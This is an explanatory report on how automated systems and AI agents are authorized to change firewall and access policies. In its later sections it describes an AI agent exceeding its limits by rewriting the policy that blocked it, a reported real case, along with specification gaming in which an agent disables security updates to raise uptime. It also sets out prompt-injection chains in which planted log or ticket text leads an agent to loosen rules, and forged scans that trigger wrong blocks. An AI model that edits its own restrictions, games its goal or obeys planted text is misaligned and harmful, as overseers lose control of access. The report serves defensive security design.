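# Authorizing automated systems to change security rules

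## Acting under a rule and changing a rule

Computer systems use rules to decide whether to grant access. A firewall, the device or program between two networks, checks each connection against a list of conditions and allows or blocks it. A company's login service does much the same with people and applications. Security engineers call such a stored set of rules a *policy*. People used to write and edit policies, and software only applied them. Security software now edits policies too. Some of this software is an *AI agent*, a system that uses a language model to choose its own steps and carries them out through software tools.

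Software that edits a policy needs an *administrative right*, which is permission to change a policy, the information the policy uses, or the list of those who may change either. This is different from permission to do what the policy already allows, but the two are easy to confuse because one program, logged in through one account, may hold both. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) list agents that "either take or recommend security actions" among the uses they may study. They attach an elevated risk to these agents because the data the agents read is sensitive. The power to change rules is another reason, and probably a more important one.

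### Four kinds of authority

A hypothetical freight company has 900 employees. A firewall separates its network from the internet, and a central access policy determines which employees, on which devices, may open which internal applications. An AI agent reads and responds to alerts from malware scanners. Older response software follows playbooks, which are steps someone wrote in advance for each kind of alert, but this agent chooses its own steps. It runs under a *service account*, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person, and the account's permissions limit what the agent can do.

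Suppose an access policy contains a rule that lets an agent cut a laptop off from the network when a scanner reports malware on it. An agent that does so acts under the rule and leaves it unchanged. The agent may still need judgment, for example to work out which of two similarly named laptops the alert refers to. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on the subject, separates decisions that resolve a choice within an existing grant of authority from decisions that expand the grant. In its example, an assistant may send a report to a partner firm's contact. Looking up the contact in a trusted directory and finding that it is Alice resolves a choice, as does identifying the right laptop. Copying in Bob because a retrieved document contains an instruction to do so expands the grant.

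The laptop had been sending files to an address abroad. The firewall has a rule to refuse any connection with an address on a blocklist, and the agent adds this address to the list. The agent has not changed the rule itself, only *policy data*, which is information that a system looks up when it applies a rule.

Next the agent finds that the malware came in through a port (a numbered entrance for network traffic) that the firewall leaves open to the whole internet. It edits the policy itself by writing a new rule that closes the port.

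Another kind of edit changes who may edit the rules. The firewall's settings state that members of a group named network-admins may change its rules, and an edit could replace that group with another or add the agent's account beside it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the term *self control* for a scheme in which each authorization specifies who may change it. Under such a scheme, there is still the question of who may change that specification, and so on up a chain that ends only at an account the company trusts outright.

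A login does not determine which of these the agent may do. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without authorizing everything the agent could do there. In the guide's example, an agent that pays invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but renewing means entering a contract, and nobody gave it that task.

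### When data does the work of a rule

A decision is a function *f*(*P*, *D*, *r*) of the policy *P*, the policy data *D* and the request *r*. Someone who can change *D* may therefore be able to produce the same decision for every request as a rewritten *P* would. Companies may still be tempted to grant the right to edit policy data more freely than the right to edit rules, because it seems more limited.

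Firewall blocklists commonly accept ranges of addresses as well as single ones. A range is written with a slash followed by the number of leading bits that are fixed. In the older and still common 32-bit form of internet address, an entry ending in /32 covers one address, /24 covers 256, /8 covers about 16.8 million, and 0.0.0.0/0 covers all 4.3 billion. By adding this last entry, an agent can turn "refuse connections with listed addresses" into "refuse all connections" without editing the rule.

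Changing a group's membership can have the same effect as changing a rule. If a rule lets members of finance-admins open the payroll application, adding a contractor to that group has the same effect as adding a rule that names the contractor. If the group is network-admins, this edit to policy data changes who may edit the firewall's rules. Both operations are called "add a member", so judging their importance requires knowing which rules use the group.

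Modern systems use a lot of policy data. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a 2020 design guide for networks that trust no request by default, lists inputs to access decisions that include each device's patch state, feeds of newly discovered threats, activity logs, and identity records with each person's role. Anyone who can write to one of these sources has some influence over who gets access. For example, marking an unpatched laptop as patched could be enough to let it connect.

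A rule change can tighten or loosen access. Let *A* be the set of requests that the system allows before the change and *A′* the set it allows after. A *tightening* change only removes access, so *A′* lies wholly inside *A*. A *loosening* change puts at least one request into *A′* that was not in *A*, so a change that withdraws ten permissions and adds one counts as loosening. The same entry can tighten access if added to a blocklist and loosen it if added to a list of permitted visitors. Tightening is safer if the worry is intruders, but it can still do harm. Adding 0.0.0.0/0, which covers every IPv4 address, to the blocklist only removes access, yet it would stop the freight company's business with the outside world.

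### Where a change enters

When an employee clicks on the payroll application, an *enforcement point*, the component that applies a policy to each request, intercepts the click. In the design that NIST describes, the enforcement point forwards the request to a program called the policy administrator, which passes it to a policy engine. The engine reads the rules and the policy data, computes a decision and logs it. The policy administrator then carries out the decision by configuring the enforcement point to open a connection or signalling it to shut the connection down. The engine and administrator together make up the policy decision point. A plain firewall combines all of these functions in one box that holds its own rules.

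Instead of following these steps, a policy change goes through a management interface into the store of rules that the engine reads, which TechTarget's *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)* lists as the policy administration point. Policy data arrives separately, from sources such as a threat feed. The engine then bases its decisions on the new rules and data. LDAPWiki, an online reference on identity systems, lists the immediate effect of an updated policy on all clients as an advantage of central decisions, but a mistaken policy also affects all clients immediately.

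So the check that would stop the agent from opening payroll would not stop it from writing a rule that lets it in, unless the management interface has its own policy. The standards body OASIS developed such a second layer for XACML, its language for access policies. Version 2.0 of the language assumed that policies already existed and did not cover who may create them. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Administration and Delegation Profile Version 1.0* (2010) supplements *access policies*, which govern access itself, with *administrative policies*, which authorize someone to issue policies about a limited set of situations.

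When an access policy with a named issuer applies to a request, the decision point checks whether that issuer had authority to make policy about the situation. A signature can't establish this, because it proves only who issued the policy. The authority may come from another issuer's policy, in which case the decision point must check that issuer's authority too. If the chain leads back to a policy that the system trusts outright, the access policy counts. Otherwise, the decision point discards it.

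OASIS also chose not to assume that anyone allowed to perform an action may authorize others to perform it, or that anyone allowed to authorize an action may perform it. An administrator can be allowed to grant payroll access without being allowed to read anyone's salary. Likewise, the agent can be allowed to isolate laptops without being allowed to set or change the conditions for isolating them. It is harder to determine what a chain of such rights allows in combination, and researchers have built formal models for this problem.

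### Why a change needs its own authorization

The company could still decide that whoever may act under a rule may also edit it. Four features of policy changes count against this.

A policy change stays in effect after the incident that prompted it. An isolated laptop also stays isolated until someone releases it, but its owner will soon call to report the problem. A firewall rule keeps governing connections after staff have closed the alert and even after the company has withdrawn the agent's credentials, because revoking credentials does not undo changes already made with them. OpenAI therefore advises security teams to expire an agent's temporary authority when its task ends and to review any lasting effects.

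A rule change also decides requests that nobody has made yet. A person approving the isolation of one laptop can know the laptop, its owner and the alert, but closing a port affects every future connection that matches the rule, including that of a customs broker who uses the port once a month. Honest mistakes matter as much as malice here. NIST warns that an administrator with access to the policy engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes that disrupt operations, and it calls for every change to be logged and open to audit.

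An agent acting under a rule can do harm only up to the rule's limit, but an agent that can edit the rule can change that limit, including for its own access. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends that organizations prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Read literally, that would cover changes to the agent's own account. It would less clearly cover a new rule admitting all service accounts to payroll, which would also expand the agent's access. The ability to edit rules is a risk even if the agent has no harmful intentions. NIST notes that an attacker who can interact with a software agent might trick it into granting the attacker greater access. The agent may also have logged in with a simple key, where a human administrator would have needed a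 second proof of identity.

Finally, a rule change can remove evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both because its permissions allow it. This agent misuses a permission to act but changes no rule. An agent that can switch off logging for a firewall rule is worse, because the connections that rule handles are then never recorded. The agencies recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a human approves it. An organization that followed this advice would still have to protect the settings that determine what gets logged.

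### How little authority is enough

The usual starting point for limiting authority is *least privilege*, a principle that also goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder. Under it, every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This is workable advice for a program that does one thing, but it is harder to apply to an agent. Booth and colleagues treat it as an open question how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable" when an organization deploys it.

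Zhou and Zhang add that the privileges an agent needs depend on the plan it picks. Suppose the freight company's agent wants to stop files from leaving the infected laptop. It could isolate the laptop, which an existing rule permits, or rewrite the outbound firewall rule for the whole accounts department. The second plan needs all of its permissions, so a tool that trims unneeded permissions would remove none of them, even though the agent could handle the incident without them. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions *A*(π) fit inside the current grant *G*, that is, *A*(π) ⊆ *G*. It would propose a scoped expansion, among other options, only if it found no such plan, so an agent that can end an incident by acting under an existing rule would have no grounds for changing one.

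When an agent does hold an administrative right, the company needs some measure of what could go wrong. OpenAI distinguishes the *reachable surface*, everything the agent can access or do; the *effective blast radius*, the harm still possible after controls are applied; and the *maximum completed effect*, the most consequential outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Suppose the agent may write to the blocklist, but the firewall rejects entries wider than 256 addresses and removes each one after an hour. A single mistaken entry can then block at most 256 addresses for an hour. The blast radius of the right itself is larger, because no control limits the number of entries.

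### The cost of a change nobody makes

A policy left unchanged also persists and determines how future requests are handled. If only the network administrators may close the port the malware came through, and the first of them starts work at seven, the port stays open for four hours and fifty minutes after the alert. Isolating one laptop does not protect the other machines behind that port.

According to NIST, the biggest risk of automating configuration and policy enforcement is that the software will mistake innocent activity for an attack (a false positive) or an attack for normal activity (a false negative). Withholding the administrative right prevents the agent from writing either error into the policy, but it also leaves the company as exposed every night until seven as a false negative would. In a notice issued after OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, the Australian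 Signals Directorate (2026) still judged that AI agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders".

Published advice differs on how much of this to allow. The six agencies hold that organizations should use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to rule out using them on the firewall at all. OpenAI, which sells agents, would permit automated response if it is limited to well-bounded containment actions that people have approved beforehand, and if human responders still judge serious or ambiguous incidents. Blocking one address for an hour fits that description, but permanently closing a port probably does not.

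Delaying a loosening change can do harm, as delaying a tightening change can. If the agent blocks the customs broker's address by mistake, the trucks wait at the border until someone loosens the rule by removing the entry.

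## How security platforms change firewall and access rules

Security software was changing firewall rules long before anyone connected a language model to it. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* describes programs that watch a network for attacks and try to stop them. These programs can cut off an attacker's connection without changing the firewall's rules, or reconfigure the firewall to block the attacker from then on.

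Many companies now change firewall and access rules through a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) defines it as software that responds to unusual network activity by applying predefined playbooks. A SOAR platform can connect to firewalls, malware scanners and other tools, and it needs an account on each system it changes.

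### From log entry to block

Suppose the freight company runs such a platform with a fixed playbook and no AI agent. One night a computer at a single internet address tries the ports on the company's firewall one after another. Intruders scan ports this way to find an open one, though researchers do it too.

The firewall logs each attempt. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which gathers logs from across the network and searches them for signs of trouble, collects the entries. If it fetches them through the firewall's programming interface, it needs an account on the firewall. Palo Alto Networks' *Ansible and PAN-OS Role-Based Access Control* lists eight categories of rights for such accounts on the company's firewalls. An account that only collects logs should need only the category for logs. A detection rule in the SIEM then raises an alert if it counts too many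 attempts from one address, which requires no rights over the firewall.

The alert starts a playbook. Microsoft Sentinel, which combines SIEM and SOAR, lets a playbook run under its own identity and permissions. According to Microsoft, staff need the Playbook Operator role to run playbooks and a different role to create or edit them.

The playbook then gathers more information about the address, a step called *enrichment*. It may query a threat feed for reports from other companies, and the freight company's records for the names of suppliers. According to Microsoft, a Sentinel playbook has to authenticate separately to every resource it uses. It therefore works through connectors, each with a service account or key for one system. Enrichment requires only read permission.

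The playbook then follows the branch written for those answers, such as blocking the address if two feeds report it and no supplier owns it. Some playbooks pause here for a person's approval, which Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* recommends especially for new playbooks. Choosing a branch requires no permissions on other systems.

The platform needs an administrative right only at this point. Its firewall connector sends a request to the management interface, using a key that belongs to an administrator account. Palo Alto Networks' *Enabling API Access* advises companies to create a separate account for such requests, limit its role and set a lifetime for its keys. D3 Security's *Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS* explains that the key for D3's own connector inherits its permissions from the account, so limiting the role also limits the key. The firewall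 can check the role but not whether the threat feeds were right about the address.

Palo Alto firewalls first hold a configuration change in a *candidate configuration*, a draft that has no effect on traffic until an account with the commit right makes it live. A successful reply to a block request therefore does not mean that the block is in force, so a well-designed playbook reads back the running configuration or tests a connection before it reports success. The draft may also contain an administrator's unfinished edit, which an automatic commit could put into force along with the block.

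Finally, the playbook writes what it did into the incident's record. In Sentinel, this requires the Responder or Contributor role, because a Reader cannot update incidents.

### Ways to carry out a block

The playbook's author can choose among several ways to block, and they require quite different rights.

| Method | What changes | Right the connector needs | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
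| New firewall rule | The policy | Edit the firewall's configuration and commit it | At the commit |
| Entry in an external address list | Policy data on a web server | Write to the list, with no right on the firewall | When the firewall next fetches the list |
| Membership of a dynamic address group | Policy data on the firewall | Tag addresses | Without a commit |
| Disabled user account | Identity data in the login service | Manage user accounts | At the next login |

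Palo Alto Networks publishes playbooks for several of these. One, in the *PAN-OS* collection for its SOAR platform, creates a rule that blocks an address in both directions. By default, a person must commit the new rule before it takes effect.

Another playbook in the Palo Alto Networks collection blocks an address by adding it to a group that an existing rule blocks. If the group is static, the playbook edits its list of members and commits the change, which requires the same rights as writing a rule. A dynamic group contains every address that carries a certain tag, so an analyst writes the rule once and the playbook only attaches tags. Tagging requires the firewall account to have only one category of rights, which Palo Alto Networks calls User-ID. Splunk's *Configure Cortex XDR & IoT Security accounts used for inputs* lists only User-ID rights for tagging addresses with Splunk's software.

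If the tag does not exist when the playbook first runs, the playbook creates the group and a matching rule and commits both. The account therefore needs permission to write rules for that first run, unless a person has set up the tag beforehand. Later runs need only permission to tag. If the company forgets to withdraw the extra permission, the account it uses for blocking can still rewrite the firewall's rules.

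Even the tagging right allows more than tagging, because the same category covers the records the firewall uses to match users to addresses. If a rule admits payroll staff by name, an account with this right could register a stranger's address as a payroll clerk's, and the firewall would let the stranger in.

An external list is a text file on a web server. Palo Alto Networks' *External Dynamic List* explains that the firewall fetches the file at a set interval and applies whatever it finds there. The interval can range from five minutes to a month, according to *PAN-OS and EDLs*, a guide by the technology reseller WWT. Even five minutes may be slow, since George Kurtz, head of the security company CrowdStrike, said intruders take 29 minutes on average to spread to other systems and the fastest on record took 27 seconds, as VentureBeat reported from the RSA Conference, a security industry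 meeting, in 2026.

Disabling an account blocks a person or program rather than an address. It would not stop the port scan, because the scanner has no account, but it is useful against an intruder who has stolen an employee's password and can log in from anywhere. The Australian Signals Directorate includes revoking credentials among the responses a playbook may automate. However, disabling the account cuts the employee off from every application at once. Removing the employee from finance-admins would cut off only payroll, and neither step necessarily ends a session that is already open.

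### Why list and group edits escape the change process

Companies commonly require a *change request*, a record that describes the change and that somebody must approve, before anyone edits a firewall. Editing an external list can avoid this step. WWT says the best part of external lists is that a security team can add and remove addresses "without making a firewall change request".

Many companies use ServiceNow's software to manage both incidents and change requests. Its *Create an EDL for Palo Alto Networks Next-Generation Firewall*, updated in March 2026, describes a change request for connecting an external dynamic list (EDL) to the firewall. When staff close that request, the list becomes active and can accept entries. If the company has enabled it, entries have a separate approval step, which *Approve EDL entries for Palo Alto Networks Next-Generation Firewall* assigns by default to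 an administrator of security incidents. The firewall team thus approves the rule "refuse whatever is on this list" once, and another team decides what goes on the list.

This has a technical reason as well as an organizational one. Every edited rule has to pass through the firewall's commit, so a company can attach its change process to that step. A new list entry or tag needs no commit, and a block made this way leaves the firewall's rules unchanged.

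This arrangement is reasonable if the people who approved the rule considered everything the list might come to contain, but they may not have. Palo Alto firewalls can use an external list in a rule that either allows or blocks traffic. ServiceNow recommends that a list's name indicate which rule uses it, as in "Outbound Malware IP", which helps but depends on everyone reading the name.

The list's failures also change what the firewall enforces:

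- If the web server is unreachable, the firewall continues with the last copy it fetched.
- If the firewall fails to authenticate to the server, perhaps because a password has expired, it stops enforcing the list. For a blocklist, that lifts every block on it.
- If someone empties the file, the firewall fails to refresh the list and continues to enforce the old entries.

The last of these could surprise an administrator who tries to undo a bad batch of blocks by deleting them all. Palo Alto Networks instructs administrators to retire a list by removing it from the rule, which is a configuration change.

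### What the 2025 guidance asks for

The US National Security Agency (NSA) lists agencies from the United States, Canada, Britain and New Zealand among the co-signers of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance. The guidance's main warning about automated response is that a badly configured or neglected platform may mistake normal behaviour for an incident and isolate the users or systems involved, disrupting the organization's services.

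Normal activity is hard to define. The agencies want security teams to build a baseline of ordinary activity over at least several weeks before they rely on a SIEM's alerts. If an intruder is already inside during those weeks, the intruder's activity may become part of the baseline. A baseline can also miss legitimate activity, such as the freight company's customs broker, who connects once a month. If a three-week baseline missed the broker, the next connection would look abnormal.

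For these reasons the agencies judge SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for "immature environments", meaning organizations that have no SIEM, have only recently set one up, or lack an experienced security team. A companion text for executives, also from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), recommends getting the SIEM to alert accurately before considering a SOAR platform. This advice is awkward for a company with nobody on duty at night, which has the most to gain from automatic blocking but is probably among those least able to configure it well.

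The guidance also calls for an accountable *System Owner* for the platform. This person belongs to the team that maintains it, authorizes changes to it, and should have a permanent seat on the organization's change control board or its enterprise architecture group. The guidance says the owner needs the seat to hear about new log sources. The owner could also use it to ask who authorizes the changes that the platform makes to a firewall, since that is different from authorizing changes to the platform itself.

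### Rare attackers and frequent false alarms

Attackers are rare among the addresses that contact a network, so most of the addresses that even a good detector flags are harmless. In a hypothetical example, 1,000,000 addresses contact a large company in one day, and 100 of them are malicious. A detector that flags 99% of the malicious addresses and 0.1% of the harmless ones would flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 harmless addresses. If a playbook blocked every flagged address, about 9% of its blocks would be correct.

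In general, if *p* is the share of addresses that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Raising *d* to 100% would add one correct block a day. Lowering *f* to 0.01% would help far more, making about half of the blocks correct. But NIST warns that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the detector with the lower *f* caught only 80 of the 100 attackers, the company would make 80 correct blocks and 100 wrong ones a day, and would miss 20 attackers instead of one.

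NIST found that many organizations prefer to catch more attacks and accept more false alarms, even though analysts then have more alerts to sort. That preference makes sense when a person reads each alert. Once a playbook blocks every flagged address, however, false alarms can block customers and suppliers, so a detector tuned for human review may be unsuitable for controlling a firewall.

Enrichment can considerably increase the share of blocks that are correct. In another invented example, a threat feed confirms 90% of the malicious addresses that the detector flags and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. Blocking only confirmed addresses would leave about 89 correct blocks and 10 wrong ones. This assumes that the feed and the detector make mistakes independently. If the feed's publisher uses the same detection method, both will tend to be wrong about the same addresses, and the improvement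 will be smaller.

The harm from wrong blocks depends on who uses the blocked addresses, so counting the blocks does not measure it. Most of the thousand harmless addresses may belong to strangers who will never need to reach the company. But one of them may serve a whole organization, because many offices share a single internet address among all their staff. Network Computing, a trade magazine, warned that blocking such an address could shut out everyone who uses it.

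### Forged traffic

The errors so far are accidents, but an attacker can also cause a wrong block on purpose by forging the source address on packets. The sender writes this address into each packet, and the basic internet protocol does not stop the sender from using somebody else's. Any reply goes to the real owner of the address, so a forger generally cannot complete a connection. But a port scan doesn't require a completed connection, and its opening packets alone are enough to set off an alert.

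Someone who wanted to delay the freight company's trucks could therefore send opening packets to a few hundred of its ports, using the customs broker's address as the source. The SIEM would report a scan, and the playbook would respond by blocking the broker. The attacker would have caused a change to the company's firewall policy without having any permissions on the firewall.

Network engineers recognized early that attackers could exploit automatic blocking by forging addresses. In April 2002 a contributor to the Firewall Wizards mailing list proposed that a firewall should ban any scanning address for half an hour. DuFresne (2002) replied by asking what would happen if the attacker forged the addresses of the defender's corporate partners. Network Computing described a larger attack, in which one person forges packets from every address of America Online, then a major internet provider,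 and a company's firewall responds by blocking all of that provider's customers.

In 2024, an attacker disrupted part of the Tor network through automated complaints rather than a SOAR platform, and needed only to send packets. Tor is a volunteer network that hides its users' locations by passing traffic through machines called relays. *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that the attacker sent scanning packets carrying the addresses of Tor relays and of the servers that keep the list of relays. Other people's systems detected the scans and sent automated complaints to the hosting companies. A few relays went offline for a time, and some providers blocked addresses belonging to the list servers, but Tor's users noticed nothing. Helpers traced the packets and had their source shut down on November 7, about two and a half weeks after the complaints began.

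One defence is to block automatically only on evidence that is hard to forge, such as a completed connection followed by an attempt to break in. Scanners are then no longer stopped early, but this seems a small loss because a scan by itself doesn't steal anything.

A *never-block list* contains the addresses of parties the company can't do without, such as the customs broker, its bank and its own servers. The playbook checks this list before it blocks an address. The check has to compare ranges, because a block on 256 addresses may include the broker's. ServiceNow's software offers something close to this, an allow list of addresses that the firewall is to let through. A never-block list stops only the automatic block and leaves the firewall's other rules in force, while an allow rule could let in a real attack from the broker's network. Both lists are policy data, and an intruder who can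 add an address to either one gains protection from the playbook.

Expiry times limit how long a wrong block lasts. Network Computing's *NIP Attacks in the Bud* gave another reason for short blocks: providers reassign addresses, so an address an attacker uses today may belong to a customer next week. In ServiceNow's form, however, entries never expire by default, and the shortest expiry period allowed is a day, far longer than the half-hour in the 2002 proposal.

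Permanent entries also use up space. Most Palo Alto firewall models can hold up to 50,000 addresses from external lists and ignore any beyond that. If the company in the invented example added 1,099 new addresses to a list every day, it would reach the limit in about 45 days, and the firewall would then stop blocking additional attackers. If entries expired after 30 days, the list would level off at around 33,000 addresses.

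Expiry cannot stop a forger who keeps sending packets, because each new alert renews the block. A block can also remain in force after it expires if it was the last entry in the file, because the firewall keeps enforcing its old copy when the file becomes empty. Keeping a permanent dummy entry for an unused address would avoid this.

### From fixed playbooks to AI agents

A person normally chooses a fixed playbook's settings once, in advance. In Palo Alto Networks' *Block IP* playbook, for example, the settings determine whether it writes new rules, edits a static group or tags the address for use in an external list, and whether it commits automatically. An AI agent with permission to run the playbook could choose these settings separately for every alert, perhaps sensibly, by tagging a doubtful address and writing a rule for one that is clearly malicious. But the connector's account would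 then always need the rights for the most powerful option. The agent would also read log entries that contain text written by attackers, and might mistake some of it for instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

An agent that has no account on a firewall can still act on it by editing a playbook whose connector has one. The agent's edits run with the connector's rights each time the same kind of alert arrives. The right to edit a playbook is therefore in effect an administrative right over every system the playbook can change.

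Current products differ in how much they can change. Palo Alto's playbooks can write rules and edit groups, Splunk's software can tag addresses, and ServiceNow's can add entries to a list that the firewall enforces. These functions are documented and available now, and in each one a person has set the procedure in advance.

AI agents for firewall policy are at an earlier stage. Cisco's *AgenticOps for security management* presents a policy agent that turns a plain-language request, such as letting only doctors open a hospital's patient records, into "ready-to-review firewall policy". Cisco describes agents that simulate and validate changes and prepare actions for an administrator to approve. The page is marketing material that describes part of the system as a vision and gives no release dates.

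Splunk, which Cisco owns, announced six security agents at the 2026 RSA Conference. They include an Automation Builder and a guided response agent, which VentureBeat says contains attacks at machine speed. Only the agent that analyses malware was available at the time. VentureBeat listed the other five as in alpha or prerelease through June 2026, so the announcement did not show that customers were already letting them contain attacks. Cisco also surveyed large customers about AI agents in general and found that 85% had pilots under way, but only 5% had moved agents into production.

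Some vendors connect agents to existing automation instead. *Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial from the security company LimaCharlie, shows how to build a playbook that isolates a computer after an analyst approves. The playbook's key needs one permission, which covers both isolating and tagging machines. A customer can change one setting so that the analyst's answer starts an AI agent session in place of the playbook, and the agent then chooses what to do. The tutorial covers individual computers and not firewall rules, but the design is not limited to individual computers. If a customer gave such an agent a firewall key with configuration and commit rights, the agent could rewrite the firewall's rules, regardless of which agents firewall vendors have released.

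## How AI agents misuse the power to change policy

An agent that holds a valid key to a firewall can misuse it in ways that checking the key won't catch. The agent may remove a restriction because it treats it as an obstacle to its task, or an outsider may manipulate the agent into making a change. Either can do more damage if the agent's owners have given it more power than they realized. Most of the published evidence is second-hand, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents or protection against them.

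### Removing a restriction to finish a task

When a rule blocks a step an agent has chosen, the agent gets a refusal, much like an error about a missing file, and looks for another way to reach its goal. People generally want this persistence, because an agent that stopped at every error would be of little use. But if the agent has a tool that can edit the rule, it can get past the block by editing it. A message such as "permission denied" doesn't show whether someone set the restriction on purpose or by mistake, so the agent may treat it as another fault to fix.

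Suppose the freight company's agent has to install a security patch on the payroll server. The access policy blocks the agent's service account, but that account can edit the policy. The agent adds its account to the list of those allowed to access the payroll server, tries again and installs the patch. The patch was needed, and the agent correctly reports success. But the agent can still access the payroll server until somebody notices the extra entry and removes it.

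The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies give a hypothetical example in which the goal itself is at fault. An agent told to maximize a system's uptime might disable security updates, because installing them requires reboots. The agencies call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Uptime would improve, but the system would keep the vulnerabilities that the updates would have fixed. A goal that doesn't count planned reboots as downtime might prevent this. A better goal would not help with the payroll server, where the goal was sound but the agent had a right it should not have had. Telling an agent to leave the rules alone is not a dependable substitute for withholding that right, because the agencies warn that agents may bypass such instructions in pursuit of an objective.

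George Kurtz of CrowdStrike described a real case in a keynote at the RSA Conference on March 24, 2026 (RSAC, *The Crash Test is Over*). In the fullest published version (VentureBeat, 2026), an AI agent belonging to the chief executive of a Fortune 50 company set out to fix a problem, lacked the permission to do so, and removed the restriction itself. Every identity check passed, and the company discovered the change by accident.

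SiliconANGLE's *AI agents are about to overtake cybersecurity* (2026) gave a shorter version of the story the same week. In this version, a company "fed an agent its security policy", and the agent soon rewrote the policy to escape its limits. The article does not mention a chief executive, a problem that needed fixing or an accidental discovery. VentureBeat retold the story in May and called the agent's action catastrophic, but described no damage.

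It is unclear what the agent rewrote. A "security policy" can be a set of rules that a firewall applies, or a document describing how staff and software should behave. The restriction that stopped the agent in VentureBeat's version sounds like an enforced rule, while a policy that someone "fed" to an agent sounds more like a document. Editing a document doesn't directly change anyone's access, though other agents that read it might then behave differently.

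In VentureBeat's version, the agent lacked permission yet passed every check. Both could be true if the agent had no right to make the repair but had administrative rights over the policy that forbade it. In that case, the access controls worked as configured, and the mistake was giving one account both the task and the power to edit the rules restricting it. This is an inference, because nobody has published what the account was permitted to do.

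Neither outlet names the company, the agent or the rule, and no technical report supports the story. Kurtz also has a commercial interest in it, because CrowdStrike sells products that discover and monitor AI agents. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike* (2026) records that three weeks before the keynote, he answered questions about the company's prospects by saying "We have a massive opportunity to protect AI agents." That is no reason to think he invented the case, and the head of a large security company probably hears about failures that customers would never publish. But an interested party's account of an unnamed company shows only that the failure is plausible.

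The agent's motive is the least certain part. VentureBeat writes that the agent was not compromised and "wanted to fix a problem", but Elia Zaitsev, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, told the same outlet that observing what agents do is a solvable problem and determining their intent is not. An agent removing an obstacle to its own task would leave the same edit in the policy as one following instructions planted by an outsider. By Zaitsev's standard, someone would need the agent's instructions, the request that the policy blocked and the steps in between to tell the two apart.

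VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE also give different accounts of the other incident in the keynote, neither of which concerns a security policy. VentureBeat reported that one of a hundred agents sharing a Slack channel found a defect in some code and another agent committed a fix, without any person approving the handover. SiliconANGLE reported that an agent entered a company's Slack channel and got around every security boundary.

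Still, the scarcity of public cases is weak evidence that such cases are rare. VentureBeat compared products from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks during the conference and found that none shipped with a feature to detect an agent rewriting the policy that governs it. CrowdStrike's software could record the change to a policy file but had no dedicated rule for flagging it. A company using any of these products might learn of such an edit only by accident.

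### How planted text becomes a rule change

Security agents are unusually exposed to prompt injection because their work includes reading what attackers write. An agent that checks email for phishing, for example, regularly reads hostile messages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that instructions hidden in such messages could cause the agent to download malware. If the agent can also edit a firewall, the same kind of text can cause it to change security policy.

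1. An outsider writes text in a place that the company records. Emails and support tickets accept almost anything. Logs accept less, but many of them store some text exactly as a visitor sent it, such as the user name in a failed login.
2. The company's own systems store this text. When the agent later looks up an alert, it receives the text from a log platform or ticket system that it has good reason to trust, although a stranger wrote part of the reply.
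3. The agent passes the reply to its language model together with the company's instructions. The company can label the reply as data, but the label is itself only more text, and the model may still take a sentence inside the reply for an instruction.
4. The model chooses a tool and fills in the details, for instance a request to add the outsider's address to a list of permitted visitors.
5. The connector sends the request under the agent's account. The firewall's management interface finds that this account may edit the list, and makes the change.

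An agent that may only propose changes reaches the fourth step and then gives a person a draft to review. The outsider still has an advantage, because the draft comes from the company's own agent and may include a sensible reason that the outsider supplied.

Computer scientists call this a *confused deputy* problem. Someone who lacks certain privileges gets a program that has them, the deputy, to use them on their behalf. No credential has leaked, and no check has failed in the ordinary sense. The management interface checks whether the agent has the right to make the requested change. The outsider has no right to change policy, but text that steers the agent can put any change the agent has the right to make within the outsider's reach.

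The forged port scan that got the customs broker blocked worked the same way, with the playbook as the deputy, although it involved no language model. The forger can trigger only the change that the playbook's author wrote down, whereas someone who plants text might get the agent to make any change its account allows. Restricting the account's permissions reduces this difference. If the account can only block individual addresses for an hour each, someone who plants text gains little more than someone who forges packets.

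One common remedy is to limit the agent to the rights of the person it works for, so that the interface would require *c* to lie in both *R*(agent) and *R*(user). Zaitsev recommends this, and Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study from the security company Cyera, call it a dangerous mistake to give agents excessive or shared permissions. The limit prevents a junior employee from using a powerful agent to make changes the employee could not make alone, but it does not protect a senior employee whose agent reads something a stranger wrote.

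Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI system, in which agents can find one another and share a task. Only an administrator could use the two agents involved. One read and summarized support tickets, and the other could read, create and edit records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket whose description contained instructions to agents.

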